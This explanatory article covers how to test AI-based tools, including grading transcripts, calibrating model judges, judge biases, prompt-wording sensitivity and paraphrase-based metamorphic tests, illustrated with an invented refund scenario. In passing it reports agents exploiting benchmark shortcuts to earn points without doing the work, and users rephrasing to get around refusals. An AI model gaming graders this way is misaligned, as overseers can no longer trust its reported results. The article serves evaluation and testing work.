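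The steps matter when a dangerous route leads to the same final state as a safe one. Suppose the assistant issues the refund and only afterwards verifies the customer's identity. In this scenario the customer really is Dana, so the database ends up correct, but with an impostor the shop would have lost the money. Anthropic's example of a refund agent therefore has to call an identity check, keep the refund to 100 or less and finish within ten turns. The example requires the identity check to appear in the transcript but doesn't say when. A grader can add the missing rule without prescribing anything else:

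```python
def identity_checked_first(transcript):
    verified = False
    for call in transcript.tool_calls:
        if call.name == "verify_identity" and call.succeeded:
            verified = True
        if call.name == "issue_refund" and not verified:
            return False
    return True
```

The assistant may take any other steps in any order. The same kind of rule works for the approval the shop requires above 500. It also works for a ban on opening other customers' records, since only the transcript can reveal a violation. In a well-built tool, ordinary code also blocks a refund before verification. The transcript check is still useful because it shows how often the model attempts one.

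### When the grader is at fault

CORE-Bench is a public suite in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data, then answer questions about them. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it and later 95%. Anthropic attributes the low first score to rigid grading, ambiguous tasks and a restrictive scaffold (the code that gives a model its tools and manages its steps).

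The benchmark's team separates these causes in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Replacing the team's scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it to 95%. About two thirds of the improvement came from the scaffold. The effect depended on the model, since the older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher with the team's scaffold than with Claude Code.

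The grading faults arose partly because the team had run each task three times by hand and calculated the range of accepted answers from those runs. When the three results were identical, the range shrank to a single value, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. In one case the accepted value was "96.124991…" and the grader rejected "96.12". Other tasks had more than one valid interpretation, but the grader accepted only one. The team regraded eight tasks by hand and removed a ninth, which depended on a dataset that was no longer online. The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists both the automatic score of 77.78% and the 95.5% from manual validation.

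Nobody noticed these faults when the team built the suite, because the best agents then scored about 20%, and agents that weak rarely got far enough to give a right answer in an unexpected form. As a tool improves, wrong verdicts therefore make up a growing share of its remaining failures, and those failures are the most worth reading.

METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, found a different fault in its own suite. According to Anthropic, several tasks asked the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only runs that exceeded it, so models like Claude that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored the target. For a new version of the suite, METR (2026) rewrote the definitions of 40 of the 170 original tasks and removed 15, usually because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or shortcuts let an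 agent earn points without doing the work.

Such shortcuts make a grader too lenient, and a tester who reads only failed runs won't find them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag more by hand, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the scores. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when graders assess the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Work can pass every check and still not meet the requester's needs.

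### Calibrating a model judge

Here is a possible set of instructions for the judge in Dana's scenario.

```
You will see the shop's refund rules, the database before and after
a conversation, and the conversation itself.

Does the assistant's final reply tell the customer about the refund
without contradicting the rules?

Answer PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN. Choose UNKNOWN if the material does
not settle the question.
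```

The judge needs the database because the conversation alone doesn't show whether the refund took place. The instructions contain only one question because Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each aspect of quality. A second judge would assess the tone. Anthropic also recommends the "unknown" option because a judge that has to choose between pass and fail may invent a reason for its choice.

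The harness should report unknown verdicts separately and send those runs to a person. Dropping them from the total could raise the pass rate even if the assistant hadn't improved. Verdicts that the harness can't read need the same care. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 points. But their program recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first verdict, and it didn't save the judges' full responses, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate. They recommend logging every raw response.

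To calibrate a judge, people who know the shop's rules label a sample of replies, and the team compares their labels with the judge's. Suppose they label 100 replies, with these invented results:

| | People: pass | People: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: pass** | 82 | 10 | 92 |
| **Judge: fail** | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The judge agrees with people on 87 replies, which sounds good. But it caught only 5 of the 15 bad replies, and a judge that passed everything would have agreed on 85. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

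```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

chance agreement = 0.92 × 0.85 + 0.08 × 0.15 = 0.794
kappa            = (0.87 − 0.794) / (1 − 0.794) ≈ 0.37
```

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, so 0.37 is poor. The judge that passes everything scores 0. The 5 out of 15 may be the most useful number in the table for a test suite, because the suite exists to catch bad replies. A team whose tool rarely fails has to add failures to the sample to estimate that rate well.

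*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with human labels. On MT-Bench, where people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers, the judges agreed with them 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. With three equally common labels (first answer, second answer, tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Ties probably explain the rest, because the agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie.

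The ranking of judges also depended on the benchmark. On JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. A public ranking is therefore a weak guide to how well a judge will grade refund replies, and a team needs labels on its own transcripts.

The kappa between human raters helps show what a good kappa for a judge would be. Yang and colleagues found that the best judge on a general set of comparisons reached 0.75, compared with 0.92 for humans, so it had room to improve. On a set of technical-support answers, the best judge reached 0.62, slightly above the human level of 0.56. In that case, a team would gain more from clarifying the rubric than from using a better judge.

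Graders can agree very closely when the rubric is clear. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity, three people labelled 997 answers, and agreement between pairs of them had a kappa of 0.85 to 0.89. Two model judges agreed with each other more closely, at 0.94, but this doesn't show that they were more accurate than the people, because two models can make the same mistake.

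### Bias and noise

Teams sometimes ask a judge which of two replies is better, such as one from a tool's old version and one from its new version. Many judges favour a reply because of its position, whether first or second. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order, the smallest judge they tested, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts, and the much stronger MiniMax models changed 12% to 15%. Testers can submit each pair in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie.

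Asking the same question again does not reveal this bias, because a model can make the same mistake each time. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability score, 0.992 out of 1, and also the strongest preference for one position.

The evidence on whether an answer's length affects the verdict is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges, whereas studies from 2023 had reported large effects. Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to answers and measured a bias rate of 55% for the smallest judge and about 13% for the MiniMax models. The two methods measure different things, because real answers of different lengths also differ in content, while padding adds only length. A team worried about wordy replies can run the padding test on its own judge in an afternoon.

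Verdicts also vary by chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from that judge's majority verdict, and for one question 56% did. The answers were deliberately close in quality, which made the test hard. Their order varied at random, so position bias accounts for some of the changes. Yagubyan calculated that a majority of 11 votes would match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability.

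More votes make a verdict steadier but not necessarily more accurate. When Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B as a judge, its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The model mostly repeated the same errors from vote to vote. Combining judges from different companies also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

### How the judge's instructions change its verdicts

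Some researchers argue that strict answer matching inflates the measured effects of wording, and that using a language model to judge the answers reduces them. But the judge also has a prompt, so its verdicts may depend on wording too. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 25 judges and 880 items. In one pair of yes-or-no instructions, the first asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the second whether it was "accurate". Each judge saw every item twice under each wording, so the researchers could subtract how often its verdicts differed under the same wording from how often they differed between wordings.

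| Task | Form of verdict | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | Rating from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Accuracy of a statement | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 points |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

Reducing the coherence ratings to high or low cut the loss to 7.4 points. Most of the instability therefore came from the five-point scale, which is a good reason to ask for pass or fail. The study included no OpenAI models, and nobody independently confirmed that both instructions in each pair required the same judgment.

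The surrounding software also affected how consistent the ratings were. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical requests the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time through a direct connection, but only 68.4% of the time when an agent program sent the items in batches of fifty. A team should therefore calibrate the judge in the set-up where it will run.

Other studies changed the rubric. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on a rating scale while keeping the description of each level, then converted the scores back. Every judge's verdicts shifted to some degree. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criterion, using medical conversations. Every verdict should then have reversed, but only 16.8% did in one set of cases and 32.2% in the other. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so faulty rubrics may explain some of these failures. *Are LLM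 Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) got better results when it made a safety policy more lenient, with nearly all the changed verdicts moving in the right direction. But rewording the policy without changing its meaning also changed verdicts. Listing the safe cases before the unsafe ones made three judges more likely to answer "safe".

Many judge prompts include a few graded examples, which can distort the results. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only how many of the examples said "yes". A surplus of "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another, without bringing the judge any closer to human opinion. A surplus of "no" examples had no comparable effect. A developer testing a refund assistant can easily include too many "yes" examples, because replies collected from a working tool will mostly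 be good.

### When the judge changes

A judge consists of a model, its instructions and examples, its settings, and the code that reads its verdict. Changing any of these can change the pass rate even if the assistant's replies stay the same. Suppose the old judge passed 90% of last month's replies and a new judge passes 86% of today's. The assistant may have become worse, or the new judge may be stricter.

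The team can find out by re-anchoring the baseline, which means running the new judge on last month's saved transcripts. If the new judge passes only 82% of them, the assistant has improved by four points under the same judge, and 82% becomes the new baseline. The team should also compare the two judges' verdicts on each old transcript, because the judges can have equal pass rates even if each wrongly passes five replies that the other correctly fails. People can then read just the transcripts on which the judges disagree and check the new judge against the human labels from the original calibration.

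A newer or larger judge isn't always better. Yang and colleagues compared each judge with the next larger or newer model in its family on the same items. Only two of the 18 comparisons showed a reliable gain, both from replacing the very small Qwen3-1.7B with the 4B version. So there is little reason to replace a calibrated judge just because its maker has released a new model, although replacement may be unavoidable if the old one is retired. A company can also change a hosted judge without announcing it. Having the judge grade the same small set of labelled transcripts every week gives some warning of such changes.

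METR did something similar when it changed its tasks and its harness. It ran 14 of its 33 earlier models on the new suite and published the old and new estimates side by side. The estimated length of task that GPT-5 could complete half the time rose by 55%, while the estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Anyone comparing a new model's result with an old estimate would have mistaken part of this shift for progress. METR also ran five models on the old tasks under both harnesses and found that the harness accounted for a relatively small part of the change.

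METR couldn't rerun some older models because they were no longer publicly available. A team that changes only its judge avoids this problem if it has kept the transcripts, because the new judge can grade the old conversations without access to the assistant that produced them.

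## How much do results change when only the wording changes?

Rewording the instructions can change both a model judge's verdicts and the answers of the tool under test. The size of the effect depends on what the tester rewords and how the grader reads the answers. In the broadest recent comparison, an ordinary paraphrase lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points for seven of eight models. Heavy typing errors and stray spaces lowered it by between six and ten points for all eight, and a few quotation marks around the prompt halved the score of one small model. Individual answers change more often than these averages suggest, because a new wording corrects some answers and spoils others.

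### What a tester can reword

Dana, the customer in the refund scenario, might word the request as "these shoes dont fit, refund pls" instead of two polite sentences. The shop's developers might reword their prompt, replacing "refund purchases made within 30 days" with "customers have 30 days from purchase to claim a refund". Formatting changes keep the same words but alter things such as capitals, spacing, bullet points or the order of the options in a multiple-choice question.

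Customers phrase requests in many different ways, and the tool has to handle nearly all of them. The developer's prompt is the same for every customer, so its wording matters mostly when the team edits it or switches to another model. Formatting often changes by accident, such as when someone changes the code that combines the prompt with the customer's request.

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are public sets of questions with a scoring method. Benchmarks involve no customers or developers, but the question corresponds to the user's request, and the fixed text around it, called a template (such as "Choose one option and answer with its letter"), corresponds to the developer's prompt.

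### Measuring the effect

Suppose a tester writes the request in four styles for each of five refund scenarios and runs each version once, with these invented results:

| Scenario | Formal | Casual | Terse | Typos | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes bought 20 days ago | pass | pass | pass | pass | 100% |
| Shoes bought 45 days ago | pass | pass | pass | fail | 75% |
| Question about the rule | pass | fail | pass | pass | 75% |
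| Order above 500 | fail | pass | pass | pass | 75% |
| Two pairs of shoes | pass | pass | fail | fail | 50% |
| **Pass rate** | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% | mean 75% |

```
spread             = highest pass rate − lowest pass rate
                   = 80 − 60 = 20 points

standard deviation = √( average of (pass rate − mean pass rate)² )
                   = √( (5² + 5² + 5² + 15²) / 4 ) ≈ 8.7 points

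consistency        = versions with the scenario's commonest result / all versions
                   = 3 / 4 = 75% for the 45-day-old shoes
```

Spread and standard deviation describe the pass rates, while consistency describes what happens to each scenario. Errica and colleagues proposed reporting measures of sensitivity and consistency alongside accuracy because they help developers find the cases a model has trouble with, as Alkaeed (2026) recounts in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) apply the consistency formula above to answers, so it works even for questions that have no right answer.

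The formal, casual and terse versions all have a pass rate of 80%, yet they agree on only two of the five scenarios. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, measures this variation as the average spread within a scenario. Here, four scenarios contain both a pass and a fail, so each has a spread of 100 points. The fifth has a spread of 0, which makes the average 80 points.

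```
share that depends on the case = 1 − (spread of pass rates / average spread within a scenario)
                               = 1 − 20 / 80 = 75%
```

In Sadrieh's tests of four small models on 11 datasets, an average of 54% of the variation came from particular combinations of wording and question, and on four of the datasets this share exceeded 70%. If the share were 0, one wording would always be best and another always worst, so a team could drop the bad one. Sadrieh's main score counts the words that an answer has in common with a reference answer, so part of this variation may come from the form of the answers.

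None of these measures separates the effect of wording from chance. A tool that passes a scenario in three runs out of four can produce a table row with 75% consistency even if the tester never changes a word. Testers can repeat each wording unchanged and subtract the variation they find, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did for judges. Spread can only grow as the tester tries more wordings, so a spread over 100 versions is also not comparable with a spread over five.

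### The early findings

Sadrieh collects the most often quoted figures, which come from 2024. Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting, such as separators, capitals and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues evaluated 6.5 million instances across 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that paraphrasing changed both the models' scores and their rankings.

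Cao and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with the worst prompt and 45 points higher with the best. The largest Llama 2 chat model did better on average than the smallest, but its scores varied slightly more across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.156 compared with 0.133.

The figures of 76 and 45 points are worst cases, not the effect of a typical rewording, and they were measured on models that are now several generations old.

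### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested two commercial and six open-weight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They altered the prompts in four ways:

- Word-level changes add typos or spaces, delete small words such as "the", or split and merge words.
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Added text gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement.
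- Paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, use other words or another sentence structure.

GPT-5 checked 2,400 of the riskiest word-level changes to confirm that the questions still had the same answers. It flagged five, and three human experts mostly agreed with its judgments on a smaller sample. The table shows how many points of accuracy a model lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six benchmarks.

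| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The drop of "about 21%" in the paper's summary is the 21.6 points that Llama 3.1 8B lost when the prompt was put in quotation marks. Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5, whose drop is highly uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points. Romanou and colleagues note that a language model's paraphrase may even make a question easier, because it standardizes the language. The word-level changes, though, are harsher than most real typing, since the default setting gives every word an even chance of being selected for typos.

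A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure counts every swap, including those between models with close scores, such as the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, which started less than two points apart. Line breaks around the prompt changed the order more than spaces around punctuation did. Their average correlations with the original ranking were 0.63 and 0.91, where 1 means an identical ranking.

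They also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the total variance has two parts.

```
total variance  = variance between questions + average variance within a question
wording's share = average variance within a question / total variance
```

In the refund table, the total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.1625 is within scenarios, so wording accounts for 87%. Romanou and colleagues put the share at roughly half for most of the open-weight models and above a quarter for the two commercial ones. They treat these figures as upper limits because they ran each prompt once, so the share includes chance variation.

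Wording can account for a large share of the variance in results while changing few answers. This can happen when nearly every question in a benchmark is easy for the model, because there is then little variance to explain. Romanou and colleagues interpret the high share on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, this way.

### Agents, opinions and medicine

Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from issuing refunds. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 research tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 airline scenarios from τ-bench. GPT-4o rewrote each request five times to read like a hurried user's, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments.

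```
prompt robustness = accuracy with paraphrases / original accuracy, but never more than 1
```

An agent whose accuracy falls from 60% to 54% when its prompts are reworded scores 0.90 for prompt robustness. These scores varied substantially between agents, although most agents performed well when a tool timed out or returned data in another format. The latest models were generally somewhat better. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical faults more easily than a change of phrasing.

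The formula slightly exaggerates the effect of wording. An agent that happens to do better on the paraphrases still scores only 1, so chance can lower the score but can't raise it any higher, and with 26 scenarios chance matters. Some paraphrases also change the task. In one example, the agent has to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but a paraphrase names Paris directly, so the agent no longer has to identify the city.

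Kamal and colleagues compared factual questions with questions about opinions and values, such as items from the World Values Survey. They tested Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models at temperature zero. Average consistency was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinions. The gap was very small when single words were replaced with synonyms (0.938 and 0.933) and much larger when the layout changed (0.873 and 0.743). Kamal and colleagues suggest that when a question has no right answer, a model may use the layout or labels as a cue for how to respond.

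Reordering the options had the largest effect by far, with a consistency of 0.485 for facts and 0.328 for opinions. This result needs caution because a model that keeps choosing "agree" after the tester moves that option from A to D gives a different letter but the same opinion. Kamal and colleagues explain how they translated replaced labels back to the original ones, but don't say whether they did the same for reordered options.

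The evidence from medicine is weaker than it sounds. Alkaeed concludes that small changes in phrasing can alter clinical advice and that language models aren't inherently safe. The study tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on 100 exam questions per condition. Replacing medical terms or restructuring sentences lowered the share of valid responses from 98–99% to between 93% and 96%. The study defines validity separately from clinical correctness, so these figures don't show how often a diagnosis changed. At least one replacement term wasn't a synonym, since "auscultation" (listening to the body) became "stethoscope".

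### How much of the effect comes from grading?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how the answers are scored. Many studies accept an answer only in a fixed form. If a new template leads the model to write "the second option" instead of "B", the grader marks a correct answer wrong, and the researchers conclude that the new wording made the model less accurate.

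Researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the answers both by the usual rules and with a language model as judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the usual rules ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The rankings of four open-weight models also became steadier with the judge, with an average correlation between templates of 0.92 instead of 0.30. Rule-based scoring gave equally steady rankings on a mathematics benchmark whose grader already recognized equivalent expressions, where the correlation was 0.96 with either method.

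The usual scoring rule for multiple-choice benchmarks compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options, whereas the judge graded written answers. The researchers therefore changed both how the model answered and how they graded it, and either change may have made the results more stable. The judged figures are more relevant to a tool's users, who see written answers.

The largest drops in *Brittlebench* may also come from formatting failures. Romanou and colleagues told the models to put the answer letter inside a tag, and their program read only that tag. Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.9% with quotation marks around the prompt, and 10.7% when the prompt also contained worked examples. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so a score as low as 10.7% suggests that many answers were missing or unreadable. Such failures matter in a tool that depends on the format,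 but they are weak evidence of what the model knows.

Better grading doesn't remove the whole effect. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, a strong model, Romanou and colleagues left out every question for which they couldn't extract an answer. Heavy noise, made up of typos, deleted words and extra spaces, still lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%. Reasoning step by step first helped only slightly, with accuracy falling from 93.0% to 90.6%, a drop of 2.4 points instead of 2.8.

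The airline results of Rabanser and colleagues are also hard to explain by rigid matching, because τ-bench grades the final state of the database, not the reply. Rigid matching could more easily explain results on GAIA, whose grader requires an exact match after minor clean-up.

Variation also remains in a large study that used a model judge throughout. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, and Grok-4-fast to score all 132,000 responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with a high average score varied less across their variants. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but part of the pattern comes from the 100-point ceiling, because scores that average 98 have little room to vary. The variants also go beyond rewording, since one of the five styles adds unrelated information and another adds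 ambiguity, and both can reasonably change the answer.

To validate their judge, Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions received the same verdict every time. The figure was 88% for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 52% for the very difficult GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues take these results as a sign of stability, but they also mean that for more than a quarter of the questions, a developer could get a different outcome by choosing another equivalent template.

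On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's average accuracy hardly changed between prompt templates, but 14% of the sampled questions went from right to wrong, or the reverse, under at least one template. Rigid grading probably explains most of the very large gaps in average scores, at least for multiple-choice questions. It doesn't explain the changes in individual answers, which customers are more likely to notice than a change in the average.

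### Why the model reacts to wording

Rewording a prompt changes the probabilities of everything the model might write next. An answer with a wide lead stays the most probable, but two nearly tied answers can switch places. This fits a result from Zhuo and colleagues, which Alkaeed cites, that answers are more stable when the model is more confident.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for a more detailed explanation in 50 open-weight models. They measured the joint effect of groups of words on the model's score for the right answer. Their example is "He is a green hand", in which "green hand" means a beginner, a meaning that neither word has alone. With all other words hidden, the joint effect of the pair is

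```
effect = v(both words) − v("green" only) − v("hand" only) + v(neither word)
```

where v is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives to the right answer. Added together, the effects of all groups reproduce the model's score exactly.

Qin and colleagues then changed the capitalization and separators in the template and recalculated the effects for the same question. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important effects changed direction, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Effects involving many words were the least stable. The method describes where the score changes, but even an exact breakdown of the score doesn't prove that the model computes its answer in those parts.

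### What reduces sensitivity

By the same measure, Qin and colleagues found lower sensitivity in larger models and in models fine-tuned (trained further) to follow instructions. Models that use their whole network for every token were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of it. Worked examples in the prompt also lowered sensitivity, and the first example usually lowered it most. All four factors mainly stabilized the effects of small groups of words, which were already the most stable.

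The results for accuracy are less consistent. In *Brittlebench*, the worst word-level change lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy by 9.4 points at 8 billion parameters and 7.1 at 70 billion, so the larger model was slightly less affected. Worked examples reduced the loss caused by quotation marks from 6.7 to 4.2 points in Llama 3.3 70B, but increased it from 16.5 to 27.3 in Qwen3-8B. A team that adds examples to its developer's prompt should therefore measure the effect on its own model.

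Other remedies work at the time of use. Sadrieh describes methods that ask the same question in several wordings and combine the answers, which multiplies the computation needed. Calibration methods send the model an empty input such as "N/A" to see which answer it favours without any evidence, then correct for that preference. These methods don't change the model itself, and a team has to repeat them for each new task or request.

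Xie and colleagues use a program to rewrite the instruction before it reaches the model. The program replaces vague phrases with technical terms, so "check the inputs" might become "validate function parameters", and adds explicit directions. This reduced the variation in scores for programming tasks by 40.7%. However, the program also sets some things the user left open, such as whether the answer should use bullet points.

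Sadrieh tries to remove this sensitivity to wording during training. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Each step uses examples to compute an adjustment up or down for every parameter, and the adjustments computed from an example are together called its gradient. A common approach is to train on several phrasings of every example and average their gradients. But Sadrieh found that for 57% of the parameters in a small Llama model, at least two phrasings gave adjustments in opposite directions. Averaging cancelled about a fifth of the adjustment.

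Suppose three phrasings would change one parameter by +3, +2 and −4. The average is 0.33, so the parameter hardly moves. Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, first discards the smallest changes across the model. It then adds up the remaining changes for each parameter and averages only those with the same sign as the total. Here the total is positive, so the result is +2.5. A variant called Prompt-DARE discards changes at random instead.

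In models of about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, which Sadrieh trained in full, these methods nearly halved the variance between wordings of the same question, with little loss of accuracy. Ordinary training on many phrasings produced the highest accuracy but didn't reliably reduce that variance. For the two models with 8 billion parameters, Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters. It isn't known whether these methods would help the much larger models behind most commercial tools, and a team that rents its model can't apply them.

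### Scores from a single wording

Adding questions to an evaluation doesn't reduce the error that comes from using only one wording. Suppose scores vary between reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points. A score from one randomly chosen wording would then typically differ from the average across wordings by about 3 points, however many questions the test has. Averaging over nine wordings would reduce the typical error to about 1 point.

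Using the same wording for two models doesn't solve this, because a wording that suits one may not suit the other. A one-point lead on a single template is weak evidence that a model is better. A comparison is more convincing if it reports the difference under each of several templates and the number of answers the grader couldn't read. The same applies to comparing two versions of a tool, since the prompt that works best with a model may not work best after the model is updated.

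The right summary depends on the consequences of a failure. In the refund table, the average pass rate is 75% and the worst style has 60%, but only one scenario in five passes in every style. The average is informative for refunds because each customer usually asks in one way. A safety evaluation might test whether a model refuses to help with a dangerous request. A user who is refused can rephrase and try again, so the share of requests that the model refuses in every wording matters more. That share can be far below the refusal rate for any single wording. Paraphrases are also a mild test here, because someone trying to get around a refusal will try much more than synonyms.

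Kamal and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't treat a model's answer to a political or moral question as a stable belief unless it stays the same when the question is reworded. Suppose researchers running a safety evaluation ask a model to choose between letting people switch it off and finishing its task. If the choice changes with the order of the options, the evaluation has measured a preference for a position on the list.

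## How is a paraphrase test built, and when does a failure mean a fault?

A paraphrase test shows how a shop's own assistant reacts when customers word a request differently, which benchmark results can't show. The tester sends the assistant several versions of one request and checks that the outcome stays the same. Nobody has to supply the right answer in advance, so it is easy to write many of these tests. But some failures are false alarms, either because the rewording changed the request or because the assistant would have given different answers to the original wording if sent it twice.

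### Checking answers against each other

A paraphrase test is a form of metamorphic testing, a method that T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu introduced in 1998. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, illustrates the idea with squaring. A tester who doesn't know the square of 7,316 can still test a squaring program by running it on 7,316 and −7,316, because a number and its negative have the same square. If the results differ, the program has a fault.

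A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define it as an implication, which for two inputs reads:

```
if  R_i(x1, x2)  then  R_o(f(x1), f(x2))
```

Here f is the program, x1 is the source input, and x2 is the follow-up input, which the tester makes from the source. R_i is a relation between the inputs, and R_o is the relation the outputs must then satisfy. For squaring, R_i is x2 = −x1 and R_o is f(x1) = f(x2). For a paraphrase test, R_i is "x2 means the same as x1" and R_o is "both lead to the same decision". The test fails if R_i holds and R_o doesn't.

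The relation doesn't specify a correct output, so a tester can write it once and apply it to any number of inputs. A shop with 10,000 old customer messages could reword each one and test the assistant on all the pairs without labelling the correct outcomes.

Because the test has no known correct answers to compare against, a violation shows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but not which. Agreement doesn't show that either output is right, since a program that returns 5 for every number also passes the squaring test.

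### Relations that require a different result

An assistant that refused every refund would pass every paraphrase test, so a suite also needs relations that require the result to change. These examples start from Dana's scenario, in which the shop owes a refund of 80.00 for shoes bought 20 days ago.

| Change | Required result |
|---|---|
| Reword the request | Same decision |
| Add "Don't refund anything yet, I'm only asking" | No refund |
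| Move the purchase back to 45 days ago | No refund |
| Raise the price by 10.00 | Refund rises by 10.00 |

CheckList's invariance and directional tests are relations of these two kinds. Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated their relations explicitly, and collected 191 relations for 24 kinds of task, which they put online as the *Metamorphic Relations Catalog For Testing NLP Systems*. Most entries require equivalent outputs, and the next largest group requires different ones. A few are more specific. For example, adding positive text to a review must make its sentiment score more positive.

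A test that requires only a different outcome is weak. If Dana writes "I don't want my money back, I want a bigger size", the assistant shouldn't issue a refund, but an assistant that refunds half the price would still pass. A better test names the new outcome wherever the shop's rules settle it. Adding a negation doesn't always change the correct outcome, either. "The shoes fit, but I don't like them" reverses Dana's reason, yet the refund is still due because the rules don't require a reason.

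### A paraphrase test for Dana's refund

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, divides a metamorphic test into four phases: choosing source inputs, transforming them, running the system and checking whether the outputs relate as expected. Testing a tool built on a language model also requires checking the transformed text and running each version several times.

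The source input is Dana's message. Before rewording it, the tester notes the facts the decision depends on: the customer has one pair of shoes, wants money and not an exchange, and is asking for it now. A rewording must keep these facts but may change anything else. The message doesn't need to include the date or price because they are in the order database.

Customers' real messages are the best source of rewordings, but software can supply more. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a free testing program that uses ordinary code for simple changes, such as random spaces, and a language model for paraphrases. Suppose the tester has collected three candidates:

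```
original   Hi, the shoes I bought don't fit. I'd like my money back.
A          shoes dont fit, refund pls
B          The shoes you sent me are the wrong size. Please refund me.
C          My shoes don't fit. How do refunds work?
```

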